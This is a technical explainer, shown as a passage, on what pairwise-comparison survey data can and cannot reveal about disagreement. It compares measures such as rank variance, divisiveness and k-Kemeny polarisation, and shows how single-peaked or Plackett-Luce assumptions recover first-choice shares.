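# When pairwise comparisons are enough to describe disagreement: single-peaked and Plackett-Luce preferences

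## What pairwise comparisons record and what they hide

In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses which of two options they prefer. Psychologists have used the format since the 1920s, and opinion surveys, public consultations and election studies use it today. The organisers usually summarise the answers in a table that gives the share of people who chose each option in every pair. The table makes it fairly easy to see which options are popular, but much harder to see how people disagree, such as whether they have split into hostile camps or their tastes simply vary in every direction. Two populations can differ in this respect and still produce the same table. The table is enough for many purposes if people's preferences have one of two structures, known as single-peakedness and the Plackett-Luce model.

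### Why surveys ask for pairs

Pairwise comparisons have practical advantages. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, describe All Our Ideas, a free website they built where anyone can run a survey of pairwise comparisons. Each question is short, and respondents can answer one or several hundred. The software picks the pairs, so a person who wants to promote a favourite idea must click through many questions before it appears. Respondents also cannot say that everything matters equally, which is useful to a planner with a limited budget. The New York City Mayor's Office began a survey on the site in October 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city, starting with 25 of its own. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and contributed 464 more ideas. Hardly anyone would have ranked a list that long. Completely sorting even ten options can take one person 22 comparisons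 or more.

According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), ratings can be cheaper and easier for people to give than pairwise comparisons, but the meaning of a comparison is unambiguous.

Organisers often want to know where people disagree as well as what they like. In *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) point out that the deliberation platform Polis highlights the proposals with the narrowest voting margins alongside those that command consensus. In *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data*, Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues (2022) asked visitors to two websites to choose among policies from that year's French and Brazilian presidential campaigns. They observe that a proposal can land in the middle of the overall order either because people are lukewarm about it or because some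 support it strongly while others reject it.

A proposal to restore French border controls by leaving the Schengen agreements ranked 36th of 120 in France. It won 65.2% of its comparisons among participants on the right and centre-right, and 26.9% among those on the left. The participants were volunteers, mostly male and left-leaning, so these figures do not represent the French electorate. Navarrete and colleagues suggest that divisive proposals are where groups might bargain or where a public debate would be worth holding, opportunities that a lukewarm proposal does not offer.

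### The basic terms

A *ranking* orders all the options from best to worst, without ties. Three options a, b and c have six possible rankings, and "a-b-c" means a first, b second and c last. A *preference profile* gives the share of voters in a population who hold each ranking. "Voter" means anyone whose preferences are being described, whether or not there is an election.

The *pairwise proportion* p_ab is the share of voters who rank a above b. Since there are no ties, p_ba = 1 − p_ab, and one number per pair is enough.

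The *first-choice share* p_S(a) is the share of voters who rank a first among the options in a set S, and so would choose a if only those options were available. When S contains just a, b and c, we write p_abc(a).

The *plurality matrix*, which Ouaguenouni and colleagues introduced, has a row of first-choice shares for every set of two or more options. The rows for sets of two are the pairwise proportions, so an ordinary pairwise survey fills in only those rows.

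These definitions assume that every voter has a fixed ranking and answers each question by consulting it. Real respondents do not always do this, as discussed below.

### Two populations with the same pairwise proportions

In the *uniform population*, one sixth of the voters hold each of the six rankings of a, b and c. In the *two-camp population*, half the voters hold the ranking a-b-c and half hold c-b-a.

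In the uniform population, three of the six rankings put a above b (a-b-c, a-c-b and c-a-b), so p_ab is 1/2. In the two-camp population, the first camp puts a above b and the second puts b above a, so p_ab is again 1/2. The other two pairs are also split evenly in both populations. The two populations' choices differ only when all three options are offered together.

| First-choice share | Uniform population | Two-camp population |
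|---|---|---|
| a from {a, b} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a from {a, c} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b from {b, c} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a from {a, b, c} | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| b from {a, b, c} | 1/3 | 0 |
| c from {a, b, c} | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Everybody in the two-camp population ranks option b second, which makes it an obvious compromise, while in the uniform population b has no special position. A mediator would treat the two situations very differently, but couldn't tell them apart from the pairwise proportions.

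*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) calls these two cases "uniformity" and "antagonism", and treats the first as perfect diversity and the second as perfect polarisation. The common agreement index, which averages the gap between the two sides over all pairs, is 0 for both.

Many other populations produce the same table. Voters who prefer b to c but do not put b first among the three must rank a above b, so their ranking is a-b-c. The share of a-b-c voters is therefore p_bc − p_abc(b), and similar subtractions give the shares of the other five rankings. If every pair splits evenly, a-b-c and its reverse each have a share of 1/2 minus b's first-choice share. The three first-choice shares can then be any numbers that add up to 1, as long as none is above 1/2. The uniform population is in the middle of this range, and the two-camp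 population is at one corner.

Ouaguenouni and colleagues use a slightly different formal version of the example. Half the voters put a first and half put it last, with b and c in random order, so the first-choice shares are 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c. The matrix printed in the paper mistakenly gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which are the shares for a population split into two camps with c in the middle. The error doesn't affect the argument, because all these populations have the same pairwise proportions.

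### Where the information goes

A voter ranks *a* first among *a*, *b* and *c* when they prefer *a* to both *b* and *c*. The pairwise table gives the number of voters who hold each preference, but not the number who hold both. Similarly, if half of a town's residents own a car and half own a dog, the share who own both could be anything from zero to half.

In the uniform population, two thirds of the voters who prefer a to b also prefer a to c, while in the two-camp population all of them do. Of the voters who prefer b to a, two thirds also prefer b to c in the uniform population, but none do in the two-camp population. An MIT team proved a related result for models in which people's tastes for different options may be correlated. Two-way comparisons alone carry no information about the correlations, but rankings of three options from many people do, according to MIT News' *When it comes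 to predicting people’s preferences*.

The amount of information that pairwise comparisons leave out of a profile grows quickly with the number of options. The table below shows the number of free parameters in the pairwise comparisons and in the full profile.

| Options | Pairwise proportions | Plurality matrix | Preference profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| 10 | 45 | 4,097 | 3,628,799 |

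With three options, the plurality matrix determines the whole profile, by the subtractions given above. With four or more, different profiles can share the same full matrix. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, illustrate this with an example from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. In one population, half the voters hold a-b-c-d and half hold b-a-d-c. In another, half hold a-b-d-c and half hold b-a-c-d. Every first-choice share is the same in both, for every set of options. The populations differ in whether the voters who prefer a to b also prefer c to d. No amount of first-choice data can reveal this, because c and d come first only when a and b are both unavailable, and then the data don't show which of a and b the voter prefers.

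### Aggregated and voter-linked answers

The pairwise table loses information because it contains only *aggregated* answers, which are totals for each pair with no record of who said what. *Voter-linked* answers keep each person's responses together. If the same people answer both the a-b question and the a-c question, a surveyor can count those who chose a both times. With three options, three linked answers from each person give the full ranking. Both kinds of answers come from the same question format, so "pairwise data" can mean either, and it is worth finding out which before drawing any conclusion.

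*Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 3,510 US faculty members each made about 46 comparisons between journals and other places to publish. A ranking based on everyone else in the field correctly predicted a person's choices 79.2% of the time in economics and 66.5% in computer science. The lower figure evidently reflects different preferences among computer scientists rather than careless answers, because only 3.3% of all answers conflicted with the ranking inferred from the same person's own responses, and this share varied little between fields. Totals for each pair could not have ruled out carelessness, because they don't show which answers came from the same person.

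LM Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models, is at the opposite extreme. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) reports that its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A user who voted once has no other vote to link to the first, and recruiting more such users does not help. The paper cites earlier work in which one comparison per user could fail to identify even the option with the highest average utility, however many users took part.

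Asking the same person about the same pair twice gives different information from linking her answers across pairs. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three possible explanations for an anonymous 50–50 split on a single question. Half the people may firmly prefer each side, everyone may be wavering and might answer differently tomorrow, or nobody may have a preference and the form forced them to pick. In all three cases, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time. But if the same person answers twice, someone with a firm preference never contradicts herself, while a waverer does so half the time. Repeated questions therefore identify the firm split, and an option to abstain separates waverers from people with no preference.

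Asking voters about the same pair again would not help distinguish the uniform population from the two-camp population, because in both, each voter would repeat their first answer. Telling the populations apart requires answers from the same voter about different pairs.

In the French part of the study by Navarrete and colleagues, participants who saw the same pair again ordered it the same way 79.2% of the time, and in Brazil they did so 89.2% of the time. Economists who study random choice use the same mathematics for two readings, which Lin (2026) distinguishes in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*. On the individual reading, one person's preference varies, while on the population reading, different people have different preferences. The population reading is the natural one for measuring disagreement, but a surveyor who adopts it without repeating any pairs is partly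 assuming that it is correct.

One advantage of keeping only aggregate shares, according to Ouaguenouni and colleagues, is that a platform need not store anyone's individual preferences. Many published tables contain only totals.

### How an assumption can replace missing answers

Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line, the *axis*, and each voter prefers nearer options to further ones on each side of their favourite. For example, someone whose ideal tax rate is 30% will usually prefer 40% to 50%. In the Plackett-Luce model, each option has a positive *strength*, and a voter forms a ranking from the top down, drawing each option from those left with probability proportional to its strength.

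Assuming single-peaked or Plackett-Luce preferences makes pairwise comparisons sufficient by reducing the number of unknowns. A profile over three options has five unknowns, but the pairs supply only three proportions. If preferences are single-peaked with b in the middle of the axis, nobody ranks b last. That rules out a-c-b and c-a-b and leaves three unknowns, which the three proportions determine. Plackett-Luce leaves only two unknowns, the ratios between the strengths. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that under either assumption, with the axis known in the single-peaked case, the pairwise proportions determine every other row of the plurality matrix.

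The same three pairwise splits can then imply complete polarisation or complete diversity, depending on what the analyst assumes about preferences. Suppose again that every pair splits evenly. If preferences are single-peaked with b in the middle, the only permitted ranking that puts a above b is a-b-c, so half the voters must hold it. By the same reasoning, the other half hold c-b-a, which leaves two opposed camps. Putting a in the middle instead would produce two different camps. Under Plackett-Luce, even splits mean equal strengths, which make all six rankings equally common.

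### The order of decisions

The analyst should choose a measure of disagreement first, because some measures need only the pairwise proportions and so require neither assumption. If the measure also needs first-choice shares from larger sets, the analyst has to ask whether the options plausibly lie on a line, and in what order, or whether a single set of strengths could plausibly describe the population. The pairwise proportions can sometimes contradict an assumption, so the analyst should test it before doing any calculation that relies on it. An assumption can pass the test and still be false, so the analyst also needs some idea of how wrong the answer would be in that case. If neither assumption is credible, the analyst has to decide what else to ask and whom to ask, perhaps collecting choices among three options or several linked pairs from each person. Someone working from a table that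 another organisation published years ago may be unable to collect more data, and may have to report that the figures fit a divided population and a merely varied one equally well.

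## Choosing a measure of disagreement and finding what data it needs

Ouaguenouni and colleagues classify measures of disagreement by the data they require. For any set of options, the first-choice shares are the proportions of voters who would choose each option from that set. The *level* of a measure is the smallest k such that an analyst can compute the measure from the first-choice shares for sets of at most k options. A level-2 measure needs only the pairwise proportions, while a level-3 measure also needs the shares for every set of three.

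Level refers to aggregated shares. Voter-linked answers about pairs can supply the three-option shares as well.

### Measures that need only pairs

The *agreement index* is the average, over all pairs, of the gap between the two sides, |p_ab − p_ba| = |2p_ab − 1|. A 70–30 split gives a gap of 0.4. The index is 1 when voters are unanimous and 0 when every pair splits evenly.

According to Faliszewski and colleagues, Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz analysed this formula in 2013 as a measure of cohesiveness. Hashemi and Endriss studied one minus the index as a measure of diversity in 2014, and Can, Ozkes and Storcken treated the same quantity as polarisation in 2015. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that it measures disagreement in general, rather than diversity or polarisation, because the uniform and two-camp populations both reach its maximum. A "polarisation" figure in a published table may be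 this quantity, so it is worth checking which formula was used.

Another level-2 measure is the average Kendall tau distance between two randomly drawn voters. The *Kendall tau distance* is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. Two randomly drawn voters differ on a and b with probability 2p_ab(1 − p_ab), and summing this over all pairs gives the average distance. With three options, the average is 1.5 in both the uniform and the two-camp population, so it doesn't show that any two voters in the two-camp population differ on either all three pairs or none.

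The two measures can give different answers about which population is more divided. Suppose voters split 50–50 on one pair and are unanimous on another. The average gap is 0.5, and two random voters differ on an average of 0.5 of the two pairs. If voters split 75–25 on both pairs instead, the average gap is still 0.5, but two random voters differ on an average of 0.75 of the two pairs.

### Rank variance

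The *rank variance* of an option is the variance of its position across voters' rankings. It is a level-3 measure, and the derivation of its formula shows where the three-option shares enter.

Suppose there are m options. For each rival b, let X_b be 1 for a voter who ranks a above b, and 0 for a voter who ranks b above a. Adding up X_b over all the rivals gives the number of options that a beats in that voter's ranking. An option that beats every rival is in position 1 and one that beats none is in position m, so:

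position of a = m − (sum of X_b over all rivals b)

Subtracting something from a constant does not change its variance, so the rank variance of a is the variance of the sum. That equals the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances between the terms.

X_b is 1 for a share p_ab of voters, so its variance is p_ab(1 − p_ab). The covariance of X_b and X_c is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product is 1 only for voters who rank a above both b and c. These are the voters who would choose a from the set {a, b, c}, so the average of the product is p_abc(a), and the covariance is p_abc(a) − p_ab p_ac. Therefore:

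rank variance of a = sum over b of p_ab(1 − p_ab) + sum over b ≠ c of [p_abc(a) − p_ab p_ac]

The second sum includes each pair of rivals twice, once in each order.

The pairwise proportions supply everything in this formula except p_abc(a). In the uniform population with three options, each variance term is 1/4 and each covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, so every option has a rank variance of 1/4 + 1/4 + 2/12 = 2/3. In the two-camp population, the covariance for a is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so its rank variance is 1. The covariance for the compromise option b is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4, so its rank variance is 0.

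Averaging over the options loses this information. The average rank variance is 2/3 in both populations because it depends only on the options' average positions, which the pairwise proportions determine. This holds because every voter uses each position exactly once, so the squares of the positions add up to the same total for every voter. Rank variance is useful for comparing options within a population, but its average adds no information beyond the pairwise proportions.

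### Divisiveness

Navarrete and colleagues introduced *divisiveness* in their study of French and Brazilian campaign proposals. To find the divisiveness of option a, the analyst picks a rival b and splits the voters into those who prefer a to b and those who prefer b to a. The analyst then scores a within each group, usually by its Borda score (the average number of options that the group's voters rank below a), and takes the absolute difference between the two scores. The divisiveness of a is the average of these differences over all rivals. The method needs no demographic data, because the voters' own preferences define the groups.

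From the formula that Ouaguenouni and colleagues give, the difference in Borda scores for rival b is:

gap for b = 1 + [sum over c of (p_abc(a) − p_ab p_ac)] / [p_ab(1 − p_ab)]

Here c runs over all the options except a and b. The 1 comes from b, because everyone in one group ranks a above b and nobody in the other group does. The rest of the formula measures how well a preference for a over b predicts a preference for a over the other options. If voters are unanimous about a and b, one group is empty and the gap counts as 0.

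On this scale, divisiveness ranges from 0 to m − 1. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) divides by m − 1 so that the maximum is 1. In a uniform population, each covariance is 1/12, so each gap is (m + 1)/3 and every option scores (m + 1)/(3(m − 1)) after the division, not 1/(m − 1) as the paper states. This score approaches one third as the number of options grows. In a survey of 41 options, every option in a uniform population would score 0.35, so a score of that size is not evidence of camps.

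The choice of score also matters. Colley and colleagues consider the Copeland score, the share of rivals that an option beats by a majority. With this score, every option in a uniform population has the maximum divisiveness of 1. Two thirds of the voters who prefer a to b also prefer a to any other given option, so a wins every majority contest in that group and loses every one among the voters who prefer b to a.

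Rank variance and divisiveness use the same gaps but weight them differently. The rank variance of a is the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by p_ab(1 − p_ab). This weight is largest when the two groups are equal in size. Divisiveness gives every rival the same weight, however few voters are in the smaller group.

Colley and colleagues let the analyst choose between these approaches by multiplying each gap by [4p_ab(1 − p_ab)]^α. Setting α to 0 gives the original measure, while setting it to 1 gives more weight to even splits. They illustrate the effect with an example. In one version, one of ten voters holds the ranking c-a-d-f-e-b, four hold b-a-d-f-e-c and five hold b-e-d-f-a-c.

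| Option | Positions | Rank variance | Divisiveness, α = 0 | Divisiveness, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | second for 5 voters, fifth for 5 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| b | first for 9, last for 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.36 |
| c | last for 9, first for 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.36 |
| d | third for all 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | second for 5, fifth for 5 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| f | fourth for all 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rank variance rates four options as equally divisive. With α = 0, the most divisive options are b and c, because of a single dissenter. With α = 1, they are a and e, which divide the voters in half. So α = 0 is better for finding small groups with very unusual views, and α = 1 is better for finding issues that split a population in half.

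### Four populations compared

Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare the measures on four populations with 15 options. The populations differ in where voters place option a, and the other options fill the remaining positions at random.

- In the *uniform* population, a is equally likely to be in any position.
- In the *even split*, half the voters rank a first and half rank it last.
- In the *small minority* population, 5% rank a first and 95% rank it last.
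- In the *mostly middle* population, about 19% rank a first, 19% rank it last and 62% rank it eighth.

| Measure | Uniform | Even split | Small minority | Mostly middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement index | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Rank variance of a | 18.67 | 49 | 9.31 | 18.67 |
| Divisiveness of a | 5.33 | 14 | 14 | 5.33 |

The agreement index is 0 for three of the four populations. It is higher for the small minority population because voters largely agree that a is worse than every other option, but only slightly higher, because only 14 of the 105 pairs involve a.

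Rank variance is highest for the even split. It is lowest for the small minority population because only 5% of the voters there are on one side, even though the two sides disagree about a as much as possible. Divisiveness is 14, the maximum, in both cases, so it shows that two groups have opposite views of a but not how large each group is. Reporting both measures would distinguish these populations.

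Neither measure distinguishes the uniform population from the mostly middle one. No other level-3 measure could, because the two populations have the same first-choice shares on every set of two or three options.

### Objections to the level-3 measures

Endriss (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, argues that adding a uniform population to an existing one should not change which options are the most divisive, since the new voters as a group treat all options alike. He shows that rank variance does not meet this requirement. Suppose two voters hold the rankings a-b-c-d-e and b-a-d-c-e. They agree that e is the worst option, so its rank variance is 0. Adding one voter for each of the 120 possible rankings raises the rank variance of e to 2.03, compared with 2.01 for a and b and 1.98 for c and d, which makes e the most divisive option.

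Endriss takes this as a clear reason to reject rank variance. Divisiveness with Borda scores and α = 0 fails in the same example, and its values match those of rank variance to two decimal places. The original voters agree about e, but they place it far from the middle, where the random voters place it on average. So if many survey respondents click at random, options that all careful respondents consider excellent or terrible can look divisive.

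One of the alternatives that Endriss discusses does pass the test. It measures how much the average Kendall tau distance falls when an option is moved to the top of everybody's ranking. The fall is twice the sum of p_ab(1 − p_ab) over the option's rivals, which is the part of the rank-variance formula that needs only pairs. This makes it a level-2 measure, with the usual weakness that it gives the compromise option b the same score as a and c in the two-camp population.

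Endriss also proves that no rule for picking the most divisive options can meet four requirements that each seem modest. The rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike. It must not pick an option that everyone ranks in the same position, unless all the rankings are identical. And if two options are next to each other in every ranking, the rule must not treat an unrelated option as more similar in divisiveness to one of them than they are to each other. The two-camp population shows the conflict. Symmetry requires a and c to tie, and b cannot be among the most divisive because everyone ranks it second. But b is next to a in every ranking, so under the last requirement a rule that picks a and c must also pick b. Endriss suggests that this requirement may be too narrow a version of the idea that similar options should be treated similarly. The example supports him, since a mediator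 would want to distinguish b from the other two.

### Conflict between two options

Sometimes we want to find the two options most in conflict, for example to choose the topics of a debate. Delemazure, Janeczko and colleagues (2024) separate two aspects of such a conflict in *Selecting the Most Conflicting Pair of Candidates*. The *partitioning ratio* is twice the share of voters who prefer the less popular of the two options, so it is 1 for an even split. It can be computed from the pairwise proportion alone. The *discrepancy* is the average difference between the two options' positions in voters' rankings, divided by m − 1, where m is the number of options.

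Discrepancy is a level-3 measure because the distance between a and b depends on how many other options voters place between them. The share of voters who place c between a and b is 2 − 2p_abc(c) − p_ac − p_bc, according to Ouaguenouni and colleagues.

Delemazure and colleagues propose several rules that combine the two aspects. For each pair of options, they take the voters who prefer one option and those who prefer the other, and add up the distances between the two options in each group's rankings. Their *MaxNash* rule selects the pair with the largest product of the two totals, while *MaxSwap* selects the pair whose smaller total is largest. Suppose one voter ranks a five positions above b and another ranks b one position above a, while the same two voters rank x and y three positions apart in opposite orders. Both pairs have a combined distance of 6, but MaxNash scores them 5 and 9,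 and MaxSwap scores them 1 and 3. Both rules therefore favour x and y, because the two voters feel equally strongly about that pair.

The choice of rule can affect the result in practice. Delemazure and colleagues applied the rules to 5,755 complete rankings of 11 candidates from an online poll on the 2017 French presidential election. MaxSwap selected a far-left and a far-right candidate, while MaxNash selected the Socialist and a far-right candidate. The Borda rule, which is designed to select popular candidates, selected a left-wing candidate and a liberal.

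### Comparing choices from larger sets

An extension of the average Kendall tau distance can distinguish the uniform population from the two-camp population with a single number. *Optimal Majority Rules and Quantitative Condorcet Properties of Setwise Kemeny Voting Schemes* (Phung and Hamel, 2024) describes a *k-wise* distance, which counts the sets of up to k options from which two voters would choose differently. For k = 2, it is the ordinary Kendall tau distance.

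The chance that two random voters choose different options from a set S is 1 minus the sum of the squared first-choice shares on S. The average k-wise distance adds up these chances over all sets of up to k options, so it needs only the first-choice shares on those sets. With three options, the pairs contribute 1.5 in both populations. The set of all three adds 2/3 in the uniform population and 1/2 in the two-camp population, for totals of 2.17 and 2. The uniform population scores higher because its voters have three different favourites instead of two. Phung and Hamel study the distance as a way to find consensus rankings, but its average also measures how varied people's choices are.

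### Why no fixed set size is enough

Asking about sets of three, or of any other fixed size, would not settle every question about disagreement. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that for every k there are two populations with identical first-choice shares on all sets of up to k options but different shares on some set of k + 1.

The proof varies the position of one option, a, and fills the other positions at random. In a set of two, the chance that a comes first depends on its average position. In a set of three, it also depends on the average squared position, in a set of four on the average cubed position, and so on. With k + 2 options, the distribution of a's position can change while all the averages that matter for sets of up to k options stay the same.

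The paper gives an example with five options, in which the populations agree on sets of up to three.

| Position of a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even population | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Uneven population | 3/20 | 7/20 | 1/20 | 5/20 | 4/20 |

In both populations, the average position of a is 3 and its rank variance is 2. It is the first choice of 1/2 of voters in every pair and 1/3 in every set of three. In a set of four, a comes first if it is in position 1, or if it is in position 2 and the option above it is left out, which has probability 1/4. The probability that a comes first is therefore 1/5 + 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/4 in the even population and 3/20 + 1/4 × 7/20 = 19/80 in the uneven one.

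These shares differ by only 1.25 percentage points. A surveyor would need about 4,800 answers to a single four-way question to reduce the standard error to half that difference. The example proves that the extra information exists, but it might be hard to detect in a real survey.

### Skewness and kurtosis

Rank variance is the average squared distance of an option's position from its mean. Replacing the square with a higher power k gives a measure of level k + 1. This is because, as with rank variance, multiplying out the power produces products of up to k of the indicators X_b, and a product of k indicators is 1 only for voters who would choose a from a set of k + 1 options.

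*Skewness*, at level 4, measures how lopsided the positions are. It is the average cubed distance divided by the rank variance to the power 3/2. *Excess kurtosis*, at level 5, is the average fourth power of the distance divided by the square of the rank variance, minus 3. It rises when a few voters place the option far from where most voters do. For a given skewness, the lowest possible excess kurtosis is the skewness squared minus 2, and an option reaches this limit only if voters place it in two positions. A value close to the limit therefore suggests two clusters of voters.

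For option a in the four populations with 15 options, the values are as follows.

| Measure | Uniform | Even split | Small minority | Mostly middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness of a | 0 | 0 | −4.13 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis of a | −1.21 | −2 | 15.05 | −0.38 |

Kurtosis separates the uniform population from the mostly middle one. The even split and the small minority population are both exactly at the limit, but skewness shows that only the small minority population is lopsided. Its skewness is negative because most voters rank *a* near the bottom, where position numbers are high, and a few rank it much closer to the top.

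Ouaguenouni and colleagues also calculated both measures for real elections. In the 2017 French survey, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon would both look contested on rank variance alone, but skewness and kurtosis separate them. In state elections in New South Wales, several candidates' positions suggested two clusters. The calculations include only voters who ranked every candidate. Ouaguenouni and colleagues caution that these voters are probably unusually engaged with politics and that Le Pen's supporters seem underrepresented among them.

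### Measures that no first-choice data can give

Rank variance, skewness and kurtosis describe how voters rank one option. An analyst needs to compare whole rankings to find out whether a population consists of two camps with opposing views on everything. Faliszewski and colleagues do this with the *k-Kemeny distance*. They choose k rankings to represent the population, measure the Kendall tau distance from each voter's ranking to the nearest representative, and add up the distances. The k-Kemeny distance is the smallest possible total over all choices of representatives.

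In a population with two camps, one representative fits badly, but two fit perfectly. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore measure polarisation by how much the distance between voters and their representatives falls when a second representative is added, scaled so that the maximum is 1. Their diversity index is a weighted sum of these distances over every possible number of representatives, so it stays high when many voters are poorly represented even with many representatives.

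First-choice shares are enough to compute these indices with three options, but not with four or more. In Fishburn's population from the previous section, half the voters hold a-b-c-d and half hold b-a-d-c. In a population that Endriss uses for another purpose, a quarter of the voters hold each of a-b-c-d, b-a-c-d, a-b-d-c and b-a-d-c. Both populations have the same first-choice shares for every set of options. Two representatives fit everyone perfectly in Fishburn's population, but leave half the voters one swap away in Endriss's. The polarisation index is 1/3 for Fishburn's population and 1/6 for Endriss's. With four voters in each population, the diversity index is 0.17 for Fishburn's and 0.22 for Endriss's.

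The indices differ because they depend on how preferences between a and b are linked to preferences between c and d, which first-choice shares do not record. For the same reason, these shares cannot determine the number of distinct rankings in a population, which is two in one case and four in the other. Ouaguenouni and colleagues also list diversity measures based on Spearman distances, which compare the positions of each option in two rankings, among those that first-choice shares cannot determine. This appears to be a mistake if the measure is an average over pairs of voters, because such an average depends only on how often each option occupies each position, and those frequencies can be computed from the full plurality matrix with a formula in the same paper.

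The k-Kemeny measures have practical drawbacks even when complete rankings are available. Finding the best representatives is computationally hard, so Faliszewski and colleagues rely on approximations. The polarisation index of a uniform population also falls as the number of options grows, from 0.56 with three options to 0.23 with eight and 0.02 with 500, so comparing surveys with different numbers of options would be misleading. Measuring diversity with a single number requires weighting the k-Kemeny distances for each k. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) notes that the right weights are not obvious and that two earlier papers chose different ones, so it compares the distances for each k directly.

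### Which measure to use

The table lists the measure that fits each question and the data that measure requires when the analyst assumes nothing about the structure of preferences.

| Question | Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How close are voters to agreeing on every pair? | Agreement index | Pairs |
| On how many pairs do two random voters differ? | Average Kendall tau distance | Pairs |
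| How evenly do two particular options split the voters? | Partitioning ratio | Pairs |
| Which options do voters place in widely different positions? | Rank variance | Sets of up to 3 |
| Which options does some group, however small, see very differently from everyone else? | Divisiveness, α = 0 | Sets of up to 3 |
| Which options divide the voters into large groups with different views? | Divisiveness, α = 1 | Sets of up to 3 |
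| Which two options are most in conflict? | MaxNash or MaxSwap | Sets of up to 3 |
| How varied are choices from sets of up to k options? | Average k-wise distance | Sets of up to k |
| Do a few voters place an option far above or far below where most do? | Skewness | Sets of up to 4 |
| Do voters form two clusters in how they rank an option? | Excess kurtosis, with skewness | Sets of up to 5 |
| Are there two camps with opposing rankings of all the options? | k-Kemeny polarisation | Complete rankings |
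| Do voters hold many very different rankings? | k-Kemeny diversity | Complete rankings |

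## Recovering first choices from pairs when preferences are single-peaked

Rank variance, divisiveness and several other measures need first-choice shares for sets of three or more options. If preferences are single-peaked and the axis is known, the analyst can calculate all of those shares from the pairwise proportions by subtraction. With four or more options, though, the analyst cannot recover the full preference profile this way, and so may still not be able to tell whether two disputes divide a population along the same line.

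### Definition and origin

Suppose the options lie on an axis from left to right, and call a voter's favourite f. The voter's ranking is *single-peaked* on that axis if two conditions hold for every pair of options x and y, with x to the left of y:

- If y is f or lies to the left of f, the voter prefers y to x.
- If x is f or lies to the right of f, the voter prefers x to y.

A population has single-peaked preferences if the same axis works for every voter. They are called single-peaked because, if we plot how much a voter likes each option against its place on the axis, the line rises to one peak and then falls.

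In *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, Conitzer (2009) gives the size of a budget and the site of a building along a road as examples. He considers single-peaked preferences more plausible for numerical options like these than for election candidates, because a left-right spectrum only approximates what voters care about.

The definition doesn't restrict how someone ranks two options on opposite sides of their favourite. Someone whose ideal budget is 30 million may prefer 10 million to 40 million or the reverse, because the definition depends only on the order of the options, not on the distances between them.

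Puppe and Slinko (2025), in *Condorcet Domains*, give an equivalent definition: a voter's top two options, top three options and so on always form an unbroken stretch of the axis. The last-ranked option must therefore be at one end. If we remove it, the next-to-last option must be at one end of what remains. This leaves two possibilities at each of m − 1 steps, so m options have 2^(m − 1) single-peaked rankings. On the axis a, b, c, d there are eight, out of 24 possible rankings:

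a-b-c-d, b-a-c-d, b-c-a-d, b-c-d-a, c-b-a-d, c-b-d-a, c-d-b-a and d-c-b-a.

With ten options, only 512 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are single-peaked.

The economist Duncan Black introduced the condition in 1948 to address a problem the Marquis de Condorcet had noticed in 1785, that majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of voters hold each of the rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Black found that no such cycle can occur when preferences are single-peaked. This follows from a fact about sets of three options that also makes it possible to recover first choices from pairs.

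### Why the middle option is never last

If three options appear on the axis in the order a, b, c, no voter ranks b last among the three. A voter whose overall favourite is b or lies to the left of b prefers b to c, and a voter whose overall favourite is b or lies to the right of b prefers b to a. Every voter fits at least one of these cases.

It follows that everyone who prefers a to b also prefers a to c, since b must then be above c. Likewise, everyone who prefers c to b also prefers c to a. The pairwise proportions therefore satisfy:

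p_ab ≤ p_ac ≤ p_bc

Black's result follows. If a majority prefers a to b, a majority also prefers a to c, which rules out the cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If a majority prefers c to b, a majority also prefers c to a, which rules out the reverse cycle. When no pair ties, any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so longer cycles are impossible too.

### The neighbour-difference formula

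Take any set S of options and sort it along the axis. Each voter's ranking of S is still single-peaked, even if S leaves out some options from the full axis. Let f be the voter's favourite in S, and let y and z be two other options in S on the same side of f, with y nearer to f. Since y lies between f and z, the voter cannot rank it last of the three. The voter prefers f to y, so they must prefer y to z.

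Let x be an option in S, and let r be its neighbour on the right in S. Voters whose favourite in S is x or lies to the left of x prefer x to r. Since S contains nothing between x and r, every other voter's favourite is r or lies further right, and these voters prefer r to x. Therefore p_xr is the share of voters whose favourite in S is x or lies to its left.

The proportions for neighbouring pairs are thus running totals of first choices, added up from the left. To find the share for x alone, we subtract the running total at its left neighbour, l:

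p_S(x) = p_xr − p_lx

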